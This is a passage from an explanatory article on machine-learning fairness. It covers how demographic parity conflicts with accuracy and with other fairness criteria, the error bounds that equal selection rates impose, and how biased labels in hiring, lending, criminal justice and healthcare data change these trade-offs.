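Independence and sufficiency are harder still to combine, since they require equal base rates without exception. Mitchell and colleagues credit this result, and the one for separation, to Barocas and colleagues. The proof splits a group's base rate according to the classifier's output:

P(Y = 1 | A = a) = P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, A = a) × P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) + P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 0, A = a) × P(Ŷ = 0 | A = a).

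A group's base rate is the average of the probabilities of a positive label given each output, weighted by how often the group receives that output. Under sufficiency, these probabilities are the same for every group, and under independence, so are the weights. A classifier can therefore satisfy both criteria only if the base rates are equal. When they differ, even a lottery violates sufficiency, because its precision within each group is that group's base rate.

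The proof needs sufficiency to hold among the people the classifier rejects as well as those it selects. Equal precision alone does not conflict with demographic parity, although Mitchell and colleagues suggest that it does. If the company selects all 160 suitable women and 240 of the 360 suitable men, both selection rates are 40% and both precisions are 100%, even though the base rates differ and the classifier is far from useless. Sufficiency fails only among the rejected applicants, where all the women are unsuitable but a third of the men are suitable.

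### An exception with three or more labels

Grazioso and colleagues found that independence and separation can hold together, with unequal base rates and a classifier that is not useless, once there are more than two labels. Say the recorded label is "interview", "reserve list" or "reject", with these shares:

| Recorded label | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Interview | 40% | 40% |
| Reserve list | 30% | 10% |
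| Reject | 30% | 50% |

A classifier that interviews everyone with the label "interview" and rejects everyone else satisfies both criteria. It interviews 40% of each sex and rejects the rest, and people with the same label always get the same output. This is possible because men and women differ only in how they divide between "reserve list" and "reject", and the classifier rejects people with either label.

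Let M be the matrix of the probabilities of each output given each label, and let k be the number of labels. Grazioso and colleagues prove that the two criteria can coexist only if M has a rank of at least 2 and at most k − 1, and if multiplying M by the difference between a group's label shares and the overall shares gives zero for every group. No rank meets the first condition when there are only two labels, so the exception needs at least three. They consider such cases exceedingly rare in practice unless developers deliberately bring them about.

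The exception never applies to the perfect classifier. Its matrix is the identity, so it has rank k, and multiplying by it leaves every difference between groups unchanged. The exception applies only to classifiers that lose some of the distinctions between labels that the perfect classifier keeps.

### How surveys report the result

The proof contains no judgement about fairness. Authors who repeat the result add different judgements of their own, and these differences are easily lost when one survey cites another.

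*Fairness in Machine Learning* (2020), a survey of the field, criticizes demographic parity only for ignoring potential differences between groups. Strotherm and colleagues make a stronger objection, citing a 2022 review by Pessach and Shmueli. They describe it as a major drawback of the independence criteria that even a classifier that always produces the desired output, as defined by the label, can count as unfair. A few lines later, in explaining the motivation for equalized odds, they omit the reference to the label and write that a perfect classifier can be unfair.

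Tang and colleagues question excluding the perfect predictor only when the dependence between the label and the group is "unobjectionable", and they add that such a predictor may be unattainable anyway. Their survey wrongly credits the conflicts between demographic parity and the other criteria to Kleinberg and colleagues and to Chouldechova, whose theorems concern error rates and the reliability of predictions, not selection rates.

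Grazioso and colleagues write that a perfect classifier generally does not satisfy independence, but they do not treat this as a defect. In the same passage, they recommend the criterion for cases where the true label is unavailable or unreliable. Hardt and colleagues had in mind cases where the true label can be observed, as when a bank sees whether a borrower defaults.

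## The errors that equal selection rates require

When base rates differ between groups, a classifier can satisfy demographic parity only by contradicting some of the recorded labels. The base rates and group sizes determine the minimum number of contradictions. All the error counts below compare predictions with the recorded labels. If those labels are wrong, the number of predictions that are actually wrong could be quite different.

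### A lower bound

Take one group first. Its error rate is the share of its members whom the classifier wrongly selects plus the share whom it wrongly rejects. Wrong selections push the group's selection rate above its base rate, and wrong rejections pull it below:

selection rate − base rate = wrongly selected − wrongly rejected,

error rate = wrongly selected + wrongly rejected.

Neither share can be negative, so the error rate is at least as large as the distance between the selection rate and the base rate. If the company selects 50% of the men when 60% are suitable, it misclassifies at least 10% of them, whichever men it picks.

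Under demographic parity both groups have the same selection rate. Its distances from the two base rates add up to at least the distance between the base rates, so

men's error rate + women's error rate ≥ 0.60 − 0.40 = 0.20.

Zhao and Gordon proved this bound in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (2019). It holds for every classifier, regardless of its features or training. The bound also means that at least one sex has an error rate of 10% or more. *Costs and Benefits of Fair Regression* (2021) extends the result to numerical predictions such as insurance prices, where the Wasserstein distance between the groups' labels replaces the base-rate gap.

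The sum gives both groups the same weight, but the overall error rate does not. If the company selects a share s of each sex, with s between 40% and 60%, the lowest overall error rate is

0.6 × (0.6 − s) + 0.4 × (s − 0.4).

This error rate falls as s rises, because there are more men than women, and reaches its minimum of 8% at s = 60%. For any two groups, the minimum is the smaller group's share of the population multiplied by the base-rate gap. If women made up 5% of the applicants, the minimum would be 1%, but the company would still misclassify a fifth of the women.

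An almost perfect classifier can also fail demographic parity. Zhao and Gordon show that the error rates of the two groups must add up to at least the base-rate gap minus the gap in selection rates. If the base rates of men and women differ by 20 points, a classifier that is wrong about 1% of the men and 1% of the women must have selection rates at least 18 points apart.

### The fewest errors among 1,000 applicants

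The table gives the fewest errors possible under each requirement for the 600 men and 400 women, assuming the company knows every label.

| Requirement | Men selected | Women selected | Fewest errors | Who is misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 360 | 160 | 0 | Nobody |
| Four-fifths rule | 360 | 192 | 32 | 32 unsuitable women selected |
| Demographic parity | 360 | 240 | 80 | 80 unsuitable women selected |
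| Demographic parity, exactly 520 places | 312 | 208 | 96 | 48 suitable men rejected, 48 unsuitable women selected |
| Equal numbers from each group | 160 to 360 | The same number | 200 | Suitable men rejected, unsuitable women selected, or both |

Under the four-fifths rule, and under demographic parity without a limit on places, no suitable applicant loses an interview. The company instead holds extra interviews with women labelled unsuitable, 32 under the four-fifths rule and 80 under demographic parity. If demographic parity must be met with exactly 520 places, the number of suitable applicants, each additional woman displaces a man, so 48 suitable men lose interviews to women labelled unsuitable.

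In the last row, the company makes 200 errors in total if it selects any equal number of men and women from 160 to 360. Raising that number by one corrects an error by adding a suitable man and creates another by adding an unsuitable woman. At 160 of each sex, the company rejects 200 suitable men, and at 360 it interviews 200 unsuitable women. With 520 places, it would select 260 of each, rejecting 100 suitable men and interviewing 100 unsuitable women.

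The best way to reach parity also depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. If a wasted interview is more than one and a half times as bad for the company as a missed candidate, the company does better to lower the men's selection rate to 40% and reject 120 suitable men. Group sizes matter too. With 400 men and 600 women, and the same base rates, the minimum is still 80 errors, but all of them are rejections of suitable men.

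### Separate thresholds

Developers do not know the labels in advance. At best they have the ideal score, the probability that an applicant is suitable. *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues, 2017) derives the best rule for this situation. The paper deals with pretrial detention, but its argument also applies to hiring.

If both mistakes are equally bad and there is no fairness constraint, the best threshold is one half, as before. Now suppose the company must select the same share of each sex. If it has selected one woman and rejected another with a higher probability, swapping them reduces the expected number of errors and leaves the selection rates unchanged. The best rule therefore sets a cut-off for each sex and selects the applicants whose probabilities are above it. If men tend to have higher probabilities, their cut-off is also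 higher.

The company still has to choose the common share. Raising it by one percentage point adds six men and four women, which is worthwhile as long as their average chance of being suitable is above 50%. At the best share, the two thresholds therefore average 50% when weighted by group size. Thresholds of 56% for men and 41% for women would meet this condition, since 0.6 × 0.56 + 0.4 × 0.41 = 0.5. The company would then reject a man with a 50% chance of being suitable and select a woman with a 45% chance.

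Corbett-Davies and colleagues see a conflict between equal selection rates and a single threshold, which holds everyone to the same standard. They also show that a single threshold can produce unequal selection rates even when the base rates are equal. Suppose every woman has a 40% chance of being suitable, while half the men have a 70% chance and the other half a 10% chance. Both base rates are 40%, but a threshold of 50% selects half the men and no women. The best available classifier therefore fails demographic parity in this case, although a perfect one would pass.

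Separate thresholds for each group remain the best rule when the auditor allows some disparity. Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, prove this both for a limit on the difference between selection rates and for a minimum ratio, such as the four-fifths rule, though the two constraints lead to different thresholds. *Bayes-Optimal Classifiers under Group Fairness* (2022) notes that an unconstrained classifier already within the permitted difference needs no correction. *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features* (2025) finds that correcting the threshold is still optimal when the constraint covers several protected characteristics at once.

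### When the classifier cannot see the group

Whether an employer may lawfully use separate thresholds is disputed, and sometimes the employer doesn't know an applicant's group. Menon and Williamson (2017), in *The cost of fairness in classification*, show that the best rule then adjusts the threshold person by person, according to how likely the person's features make it that he or she belongs to each group. For the hiring example, the rule selects an applicant with features x if

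P(suitable | x) > ½ + λ × (P(man | x) − 0.6),

where 0.6 is the men's share of the applicants and λ sets the strength of the correction. With λ = 0.15, an applicant who is certainly a man faces a threshold of 56%, and one who is certainly a woman faces 41%, as before. Someone whose application gives an 80% probability of being a man faces 53%. When the features reveal sex only vaguely, the thresholds move less, so closing the same gap usually takes a larger λ.

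Menon and Williamson find that the accuracy lost to parity depends on how closely the two probabilities in the formula are aligned. Parity reduces accuracy only slightly when they are unrelated, but if the features that predict suitability also predict sex, correcting for sex discards much of the classifier's information about suitability.

Lipton and colleagues studied a common compromise in which developers use the group during training but hide it from the finished classifier. They prove that such a classifier is no more accurate than one that applies a separate threshold to each group and has the same selection rates. If the other features fully reveal the group, training can produce a classifier that infers the group and in effect applies separate thresholds. If they reveal it only partly, the classifier treats people differently based on features irrelevant to the job.

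They demonstrated this with 2,000 simulated job applicants. The simulated employer had hired on work experience alone, and the women averaged about 5 years of it and the men 11. Hair length had not affected hiring but was correlated with sex. The compromise method brought the hiring rates close together by favouring long hair, so it rejected some short-haired women whom an unconstrained classifier would have hired, and it helped some long-haired men. Separate thresholds for men and women avoid this because they always favour the more promising applicant within each sex. A developer can also set them so that every woman whom the unconstrained classifier would have hired is still hired.

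### Costs in lending and detention

Hardt and colleagues made an early estimate of the cost using 301,536 credit scores from 2003. The label was whether the person fell at least 90 days behind on any debt in the following 18 to 24 months, and the groups were Asian, black, Hispanic and white borrowers. They imagined a lender that breaks even on applicants with an 82% chance of not defaulting, so a bad loan costs it about 4.6 times as much as a missed good one. They then calculated the highest profit under each rule, as a share of what the lender could earn with no constraint:

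| Rule | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|
| One threshold for all races | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | 92.8% |
| Equalized odds | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity | 69.8% |

These percentages are shares of profit, so they do not mean that demographic parity made 30% of the decisions wrong. They also do not estimate what an actual lender would lose, because Hardt and colleagues counted default on any account. They used this higher default rate to make the differences between the criteria easier to see. At the score where 18% of people default on some account, only about 2% default on a given new loan. The ranking of the rules is more informative than the exact percentages.

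Corbett-Davies and colleagues used data on 3,377 black and white defendants from Broward County, Florida, to estimate how equalising detention rates by race would affect violent crime. The label was an arrest for a violent crime within two years. They trained a risk model that did not use race and looked for the thresholds that would prevent the most violent crime while detaining 30% of defendants. With a single threshold, 40% of the black defendants and 18% of the white ones were detained. Equalising these rates raised violent crime by released defendants by an estimated 9%, and 17% of those detained would have been released under the single threshold. When they equalised rates only among defendants with similar numbers of prior convictions, the increase was 4%.

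Because the number of detainees was fixed, this case resembles the row of the earlier table with exactly 520 places. Each low-risk defendant who was jailed took the place of a higher-risk one who was released, so the constraint produced errors of both kinds. A court that could detain fewer or more people would have other ways to equalise the rates.

### Why the measured cost can be small

Zhao and Gordon's own experiment shows a much lower price. They trained a neural network on the Adult census records to predict whether a person earned at least $50,000 a year. The label was positive for 31.0% of the men and 11.3% of the women. To reduce the gap in selection rates, they added a second network that tried to guess each person's sex from the first network's internal features, and penalised the first network when the guess succeeded. Increasing the weight of the penalty had these effects:

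| Weight of the penalty | Overall error rate | Men's and women's error rates added | Gap in selection rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.7% | 27.5% | 18.9 points |
| 1 | 16.2% | 28.6% | 11.3 points |
| 5 | 16.6% | 29.5% | 3.2 points |
| 50 | 20.1% | 36.0% | 2.8 points |

At a weight of 5, most of the gap had disappeared and the overall error rate had risen by less than one percentage point. This is compatible with the bound, which sets a minimum for the total error, not for the increase. On these data, full parity requires the two error rates to add up to at least 19.7%. The unconstrained network's rates already added up to 27.5%, so the bound did not require them to rise. In the last row, the error rate rose by another 3.5 points for almost no gain in parity, which is a reason not to push the method too far. Predicting a low income for everybody would satisfy parity exactly, with an error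 rate of about 25%.

The same effect appears in the hiring example. The perfect classifier must add 80 errors to reach parity. The imperfect classifier starts with 200 errors and needs to select only 48 more women. If the company picks them at random from the 224 women whom the classifier rejected, about 7 will be suitable and 41 unsuitable, for a net increase of 34 errors. The increase is smaller because the gap was smaller to begin with and some of the additional selections correct earlier mistakes. The more closely a classifier reproduces the labels, the less these two factors can reduce the number of added errors.

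### Is the cost overstated?

In *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026) trained a series of models on COMPAS data and compared the most accurate one with one that almost equalised selection rates. Accuracy fell sharply for black people, from 76.0% to 52.5%, and from 81.9% to 78.2% for everyone else. Despite this loss, they reject the idea that society must give up accuracy for fairness, and they cite Zhao and Gordon, as well as Corbett-Davies and colleagues, as examples of that idea.

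It is not entirely clear what these figures measure. The article describes the outcome as the risk of rearrest, but its appendix indicates that the label for classification was COMPAS's own score, divided into high and low. The main dataset does not record who reoffended, so Cofone and Khern-am-nuai turned to a second one with a two-year follow-up. Their published counts for 1,244 people, with "positive" taken to mean low risk as in the article's conclusion, give this picture:

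| | Black people (621) | Others (623) |
|---|---|---|
| Marked low risk by the most accurate model | 403 (65%) | 541 (87%) |
| Marked low risk by the parity model | 607 (98%) | 614 (99%) |
| Errors of the most accurate model | 170 (27%) | 151 (24%) |
| Errors of the parity model | 252 (41%) | 172 (28%) |

The parity model reached nearly equal selection rates by marking almost everyone low risk. It made 424 errors, compared with 321 for the most accurate model and 441 for a rule that marks everyone low risk. Changing the most accurate model's result from high to low risk for 136 randomly chosen black people would make the selection rates equal and add fewer than 60 errors on average, rather than 103. The extra errors are therefore due at least as much to the parity model's method as to demographic parity.

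Cofone and Khern-am-nuai argue that the loss of accuracy is overstated because they distrust the label. They cite evidence that American police are more likely to arrest black people than white people for comparable conduct, so a model that disagrees with arrest records may agree better with actual offending. This is a serious argument about the label, but their data cannot test it because they omit crimes that did not lead to an arrest. The parity model also marked as low risk 47 more people from the other groups who reoffended according to the follow-up data, and a bias against black people would not explain that increase.

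The article also summarises an earlier study by Zou and Khern-am-nuai of American mortgage applications from 2019. Their constraint reduced the difference in approval rates between black applicants and others from 17.4 to 1.5 percentage points. Accuracy fell by about 3 points overall, by almost 15 for black applicants and by almost 2 for the rest. The label was the lender's past decision, so approving an application the lender had refused counted as an error, whatever the reason for the refusal.

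## What the label records

Some applicants refused by mortgage lenders might well have repaid a loan, but the lenders' decisions do not show which ones. Several different processes can produce recorded base rates of 60% and 40%, and what a perfect classifier achieves depends on which process produced the labels.

### Five kinds of label

Some differences between groups are real and harmless, as when a disease is more common in one sex and a careful diagnosis records who has it. A perfect classifier then identifies every patient and no one else. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (Parikh, Frank and colleagues, 2026) adds that a disease can present differently in different populations, so a medical model that must ignore such differences may lose useful information.

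A label can also be accurate and still reflect unjust conditions. Adriaensen, Van Praet and colleagues (2025), in *ProbLog4Fairness*, consider a lender whose model uses an applicant's place of residence. Part of the resulting gap in approvals may come from stereotyping, but people in disadvantaged areas may also really be less likely to repay. To the extent that they are, a perfect classifier correctly predicts more defaults among them, and the bank turns more of them down. Baumann and Rumberger (2018), in *State of the Art in Fair ML*, similarly note that people who have long faced discrimination can have worse qualifications even if they are just as motivated as everyone else. Counting errors cannot settle whether an unjust cause justifies equal selection rates, because that is a moral question.

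The label is often a faulty measurement of something else. For example, police can record arrests but not offences. According to Baumann and Rumberger, Lum and Isaac studied predictive policing in Oakland and found that police would target black people for drug checks about twice as often as white people, although official statistics put drug use at roughly the same level in both groups. More checks in a district produce more recorded crime there, which then seems to justify the checks. A classifier that predicts every arrest is therefore predicting how the police behave as well as how the suspects behave.

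Other labels are past human decisions. Baumann and Rumberger imagine a company that wants to replace its managers' promotion decisions with a classifier trained on those decisions. A perfect classifier would promote exactly the people the managers would have promoted, so it would reproduce any bias in their decisions. In an experiment by Bertrand and Mullainathan, employers received identical fictitious applications under different names, and those with white-sounding names got 50% more callbacks than those with black-sounding names. If the label were "called back", a classifier could be perfect only if it used the names or a proxy for them.

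Finally, some outcomes are visible only for people whom somebody has already selected. A bank learns whether its borrowers repay, but not whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. *Don't Throw it Away!* (2022) calls this the selective labels problem. Selection can also reverse the apparent gap between groups. Suppose the software company uses job performance as its label, and past recruiters held women to a higher standard. Of the 300 men they hired, 180 did well (60%), and of the 50 women, 40 did well (80%). The women have the higher base rate because recruiters discriminated against them. A classifier that makes no errors on these 350 people may still predict poorly for other applicants.

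Favier, Calders and colleagues (2024), in *How to be fair?*, suspect a related problem in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax administration falsely accused thousands of parents of fraud. The data behind its selection system relied heavily on tips from citizens, who may have reported foreigners more readily than Dutch people for the same conduct. Fraud that nobody reported would then be missing from the data.

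Label bias is a systematic gap between the recorded label and what it is meant to measure, when that gap differs by group. Arrest records and managers' decisions can both contain this bias. *Don't Throw it Away!* uses a broader definition, under which a label is biased whenever it depends on the group at all. By that standard, an accurate diagnosis of a sex-linked disease would be biased too, so the definition is suitable only if one already believes that the true outcome is equally common in every group.

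A dataset's numbers alone rarely show which kind of label it contains. In *Underrepresentation, label bias, and proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) concede that it may be impossible to distinguish biased data from accurate data about groups that differ.

### Eighty suitable women

Suppose that 240 of the 400 women among the 1,000 applicants are actually suitable, but past recruiters recorded only 160 as suitable. The men's labels are all correct, so the true base rate is 60% for both sexes.

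The perfect classifier selects only the 160 women whom the recruiters recorded as suitable, so it rejects 80 suitable women. An auditor who checks separation against the recorded label finds no violation. Measured against actual suitability, the true positive rate is 67% for women (160 of 240) and 100% for men, but the auditor does not have the data to calculate this.

Demographic parity at 60% obliges the company to select 80 more women. There are 240 to choose from, 80 suitable and 160 not, and everything depends on the choice:

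| Women selected in addition to the 160 | Errors against the recorded label | True errors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 80 |
| The 80 whom the recruiters overlooked | 80 | 0 |
| 80 at random from those the classifier rejected | 80 | About 107 |
| 80 unsuitable women | 80 | 160 |

All three ways of reaching parity look equally inaccurate when judged by the recorded labels. Judged by true suitability, one removes every error and another doubles the number of errors, because the company selects 80 unsuitable women and still rejects the 80 suitable ones. Each suitable woman the company adds corrects an error and each unsuitable one creates an error, so the total stays the same if half of the 80 women added are suitable. Choosing them at random increases errors on average, since only a third of the rejected women are suitable.

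Choosing well is not enough if the target is wrong. If 200 women were suitable rather than 240, the perfect classifier would reject 40 suitable women. Parity at 60% would, at best, accept all 40 along with 40 unsuitable women, so the number of errors would stay the same.

### Health costs and health needs

The best-known case of label bias is a system that American hospitals and insurers used to pick patients for extra care. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined it in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019). The extra care was for people with complex health needs, but the label was the cost of a patient's care. As Favier and colleagues explain, the health system had spent less on black patients than on white patients with the same needs. The label therefore understated black patients' needs.

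The system was about equally accurate for both races at predicting costs, but not at measuring health. At the score that led to automatic enrolment, which 3% of patients reached, black patients had 26% more chronic illnesses than white patients (an average of 4.8 against 3.8). An auditor who checked the scores only against costs would have missed this difference.

Demographic parity would have made matters worse by reducing black patients' share of the places. They were about 12% of the people in the study and 17.7% of those above the enrolment score, so their selection rate was already higher than that of white patients. Obermeyer and colleagues then simulated a programme that gave places to sicker black patients ahead of healthier white ones, until the two groups were equally ill at the margin. In this simulation, black patients' share of the places rose to 46.5%.

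Working with the system's developer, they tried a new label that combined health with cost, which removed 84% of the excess illness among black patients at a given score. Favier and colleagues use the case to warn against simply rebalancing the labels, because a correction that doesn't reach the right patients can move the results even further from the truth.

### Corrupting labels on purpose

To test whether a fairness constraint helps a classifier recover the true labels, researchers can corrupt some correct labels, train the classifier on the corrupted data and compare its output with the original labels. *Unlocking Fairness* (Wick, Panda and Tristan, 2019) did this with artificial data. According to Favier and colleagues, Wick's team made the true label independent of the group, then introduced label bias and selection bias. A classifier trained on the biased data under a fairness constraint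 was more accurate on the true labels than one trained without the constraint.

This result reverses the usual trade-off between fairness and accuracy, but only because Wick and colleagues built equal true base rates into the data. A reviewer for NeurIPS, which published the paper, also objected that every experiment used synthetic data.

Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, analyse mathematically when such a recovery is possible. They too assume equal true base rates, though they admit that this is not always realistic. To support the assumption, they cite crimes that different groups commit at similar rates but for which police arrest them at very different rates. They then suppose that some positive members of a disadvantaged group are either mislabelled or missing from the data. In both cases the affected members are a random selection, so they have the same kinds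 of features as the group's other positive members.

The table applies their model to the 400 women, 240 of whom are suitable, and adds one case that the model excludes. It assumes that the features would be enough to tell suitable people from unsuitable ones if the labels were correct. The developers impose each constraint on the past files, and the table shows which women the finished classifier selects from a full pool of 400.

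| Fault in the women's files | No constraint | Equal opportunity | Demographic parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A random third of the suitable women have the wrong label | All 240 suitable | All 240 suitable | All 240 suitable |
| A random 60% of the suitable women have the wrong label | Nobody | All 240 suitable | All 240 suitable |
| A random half of the suitable women are missing | All 240 suitable | All 240 suitable | All 240 suitable and 48 unsuitable |
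| 80 suitable women of a recognisable type have the wrong label | 160 suitable | 160 suitable | 160 suitable and any 80 others |

Random mislabelling does no harm up to a point. If a third of the suitable women have the wrong label, two-thirds of the women with such applications are still labelled "suitable", so a classifier that minimises errors accepts them all. It makes 80 errors against the recorded labels but none against the true ones. Once more than half have the wrong label, most are labelled "unsuitable" and the classifier rejects every woman. A constraint then helps a great deal, because the company could reject all the women only by treating the men equally badly, which would cause many errors on the men, whose labels are correct.

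Blum and Stangl show that parity fails when files are missing. If half the suitable women are absent, the files contain 120 suitable and 160 unsuitable women, an apparent base rate of 43%. To match the men's 60%, the classifier has to select all the suitable women and 48 of the unsuitable ones. In the full pool, it then selects 72% of the women, more than the 60% that parity would require.

Blum and Stangl say that parity has similar limitations when labels are wrong, but they do not work out an example, and for wrong labels alone the claim does not hold in their own model. Changing a label leaves a person's features as they were. The best classifier therefore still selects the same share of each group and satisfies parity. It also has the fewest recorded errors of any classifier that does so, provided that

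(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r((1 − η)(1 − 2ν) − η) > 0,

where r is the disadvantaged group's share of the population, η is the share of true labels that even the best classifier gets wrong, and ν is the share of the group's positive members with the wrong label. This is the same condition that they derive for equal opportunity. In the second row of the table, r = 0.4, η = 0 and ν = 0.6, so the left-hand side is 0.52. *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (2023), which builds on their work, likewise remarks that a result it derives for equal opportunity extends easily to demographic parity.

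Equalized odds, by contrast, fails when labels are wrong. In the first row, the best classifier selects 80 of the 240 women labeled "unsuitable". Its apparent false positive rate is 33% for the women and zero for the men, so the constraint rules it out.

Parity fails in the third row only because the developers impose it on the incomplete files. Parity needs no labels, so the company could instead impose it on this year's applicants, among whom the true base rates are equal and a rate of 60% for both sexes is correct. Wick and colleagues' training method also uses unlabelled data. The NeurIPS reviewer doubted that developers could easily collect fair unlabelled data.

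### Can the data reveal the true base rates?

All these recoveries depend on the assumption that the true base rates are equal. Favier and colleagues show that the recorded data can sometimes refute this assumption. They still assume that mislabelling depends only on a person's group and true label, and ask which true base rates are compatible with the records.

Their invented example has 63 men and 37 women, and the only feature is a person's highest degree:

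| Highest degree | Men with a positive label | Women with a positive label |
|---|---|---|
| Bachelor's | 0 of 10 | 0 of 20 |
| Master's | 24 of 32 (75%) | 4 of 8 (50%) |
| Doctorate | 21 of 21 (100%) | 6 of 9 (67%) |
| Total | 45 of 63 (71%) | 10 of 37 (27%) |

Every man with a doctorate has a positive label, so random mislabelling cannot have given suitable men negative labels. Every man with only a bachelor's degree has a negative label, so random mislabelling cannot have given unsuitable men positive labels either. The men's true base rate must therefore be 71%. Among women with doctorates, 67% have a positive label, so at most a third of suitable women can have the wrong label. The women's true base rate is then at most their labelled rate of 27% divided by two-thirds, or 41%, so the true base rates of men and women cannot be equal under this kind of mislabelling.

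The same figures also fit a different explanation exactly. At each degree level, women receive a positive label at two-thirds of the men's rate, as one would expect if men and women with the same degree are equally suitable and somebody turned down a third of the suitable women. Correcting for those rejections gives the women a true base rate of 41%. Parity at the men's rate would far exceed that rate, since the company would have to select 26 of the 37 women. Only 17 have more than a bachelor's degree, so at least nine of those selected would come from a group in which nobody of either sex has a positive label.

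The test can rule out an assumption but not confirm one. In a second invented dataset, the recorded base rate is 56% for men and 44% for women. These figures are consistent with both groups having the same true base rate, which could be anywhere from one-third to two-thirds. Favier and colleagues conclude that nobody can choose among these possibilities without outside information.

When mislabelling is random, the developers need only set a different threshold for each group to correct for it. The recorded probability of a positive label rises with the true one, so the order of the applicants within each group does not change. If 60% of suitable women are labelled unsuitable, a woman with a 50% true chance of being suitable has a 20% recorded chance, so 20% is the right threshold for women.

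This remedy is not available for a perfect classifier. Perfect prediction requires that people with identical features always have identical labels, and random mislabelling would break that rule. If a classifier can reproduce all the recruiters' decisions, on new applicants as well as old ones, the 80 overlooked women must differ in their features from the 160 whom the recruiters accepted. Perhaps they had all taken a career break. Then, as in the last row of the earlier table, the classifier gives all 240 rejected women a probability of zero, and no threshold can pick out the 80 who are suitable.

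### Corrupted labels in real data

Few real datasets contain both a biased and an unbiased label for the same people. *ABCFair* (2024) uses one, about performance at school, to compare several methods for making classifiers fairer. It trains classifiers on the biased labels, applying each method at various strengths. Fairer classifiers were less accurate when measured against the biased labels but more accurate when measured against the unbiased ones. The methods that had seemed to offer the best compromise between fairness and accuracy on the biased labels did worse than the others on the unbiased ones. This is better evidence than artificial data can provide, though it comes from a single dataset.

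Ceccon and colleagues worked with seven public datasets and treated the original labels as correct. In the training data, they changed some of the disadvantaged group's positive labels to negative. In a separate experiment they removed members of that group altogether. They then tested the resulting classifiers on unaltered data. The table gives the gap in true positive rates between the advantaged and the disadvantaged group, in percentage points, for four of the datasets:

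| Dataset | Unaltered | 20% of positive labels changed | All positive labels changed | Whole group removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income), by sex | 8 | 21 | 55 | 21 |
| NIH (chest X-rays), by sex | 1 | 9 | 48 | 6 |
| COMPAS (reoffending), by race | 17 | 21 | 15 | 16 |
| Folktables (employment), by race | 5 | 5 | 9 | 5 |

On the income data, changing a fifth of the women's positive labels did as much damage as leaving women out of the training data entirely. Ceccon and colleagues infer that researchers worry too much about missing groups and too little about wrong labels. They add that researchers still shouldn't neglect inclusion.

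The small effects in the last two rows are less reassuring than they look. In each row, the classifier did not receive the characteristic that divides the two groups, so it could treat them differently only if other features revealed the group. The researchers tested this by training a second classifier to guess the group. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.93 on the income data and almost 1 on the X-rays, but only about 0.7 on the other two datasets. Where the group was hard to guess, the false labels also reduced the true positive rate of the advantaged group. On the employment data, the gap stayed small partly because the rate fell for both groups.

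Ceccon and colleagues did not impose parity or any other constraint, so their experiment concerns the harm done by label bias, not whether a constraint would fix it. They found that the gap in selection rates grew along with the gap in true positive rates. This matters for audits because an auditor who checks error rates can easily overlook label bias if the test data have the same wrong labels as the training data.

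Parikh and colleagues measured how misleading such an audit can be. They studied models that mark the outline of an object in an image, such as a face or a skin lesion, so the label is an outline that somebody has drawn. The score is the area that the model's outline shares with the correct one, divided by the total area that the two cover. In a collection of 30,000 face images, they shrank the outlines for a proportion of the women and left those of the men alone:

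| Women's outlines shrunk | Gap measured against the corrupted outlines | True gap |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 11.4 points | 5.5 points |
| 75% | 10.0 points | 17.0 points |

An auditor with only the corrupted outlines would have reported a slight improvement while the true gap tripled.

They also tested a parity penalty, which discourages the model from marking a larger share of the image as "object" for one group than for the other. This is a looser version of equal selection rates, because the decisions are about pixels rather than people. On the face images with half the women's outlines shrunk, the true gap was 5.5 points without the penalty and 5.6 with it. On cell images, the gap narrowed from 4.4 to 3.4 points. On skin lesion images, grouped by lighter and darker skin, it fell from 19.6 to 13.6 points, but the average score also fell, from 81.7% to 79.6%, so the results for lighter skin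 must have become worse.

Parikh and colleagues had more success with a model that learns each group's style of outline and then outlines every image in the style of the group with the cleaner labels. This cut the gap to 0.5 points on the face images and 6.7 on the skin lesions, but on the cells it did no better than the parity penalty. Someone has to know which group's labels to trust, and if no group's labels are good, the method reproduces their faults.

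### Correcting the label

If the recorded labels are biased, developers can try to model how the bias arose instead of constraining the classifier's predictions. *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning* (2019) assumes that the recorded labels came from someone who was biased but trying to be accurate. Its method weights the training examples differently so that training on the recorded labels has the same effect as training on the true ones.

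Blum and Stangl consider a simpler version, which gives the disadvantaged group's positive examples enough extra weight to match the other group's base rate. It works when labels are wrong or positive examples are missing, but it can fail when several faults occur together. In one of their examples, half of a group's positive members have the wrong label and two-thirds of its negative members are missing. These faults cancel out, leaving the recorded base rate at its true value of one quarter, so the method doesn't change the weights.

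Adriaensen and colleagues let developers express the suspected fault in the labels as logical rules with probabilities. One rule might be that a bank refuses 10% of the people in poor neighbourhoods who could repay. The classifier estimates whether an applicant can repay, the rules convert this into a prediction of what the bank decided, and training compares that prediction with the record. The classifier can therefore estimate that an applicant could have repaid even if the bank refused them. In their experiments, this improved both fairness and accuracy on unbiased labels. However, they generally assume that the true label is independent of the group, and developers need a source other than the records for the 10%. If the system had to learn that rate along with everything else, many combinations of refusal rates and repayment estimates would fit the records equally well.

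An auditor who doesn't know the figure can try a range of values. *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (2020) develops this approach for risk assessment tools, calculating how each fairness measure changes with the assumed amount of label bias. In the hiring example, the perfect classifier's true positive rate for women is 100% if the recruiters overlooked no suitable women, 80% if they overlooked 40 and 67% if they overlooked 80.

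It is better still to estimate the probabilities, as Adriaensen and colleagues do, from a small set of cases that have both the recorded label and a correct one. The software company could interview 60 of the 240 rejected women, chosen at random. If about 20 of them are suitable, it can infer that the recruiters overlooked about 80 in total, and it can look for what those 20 have in common.

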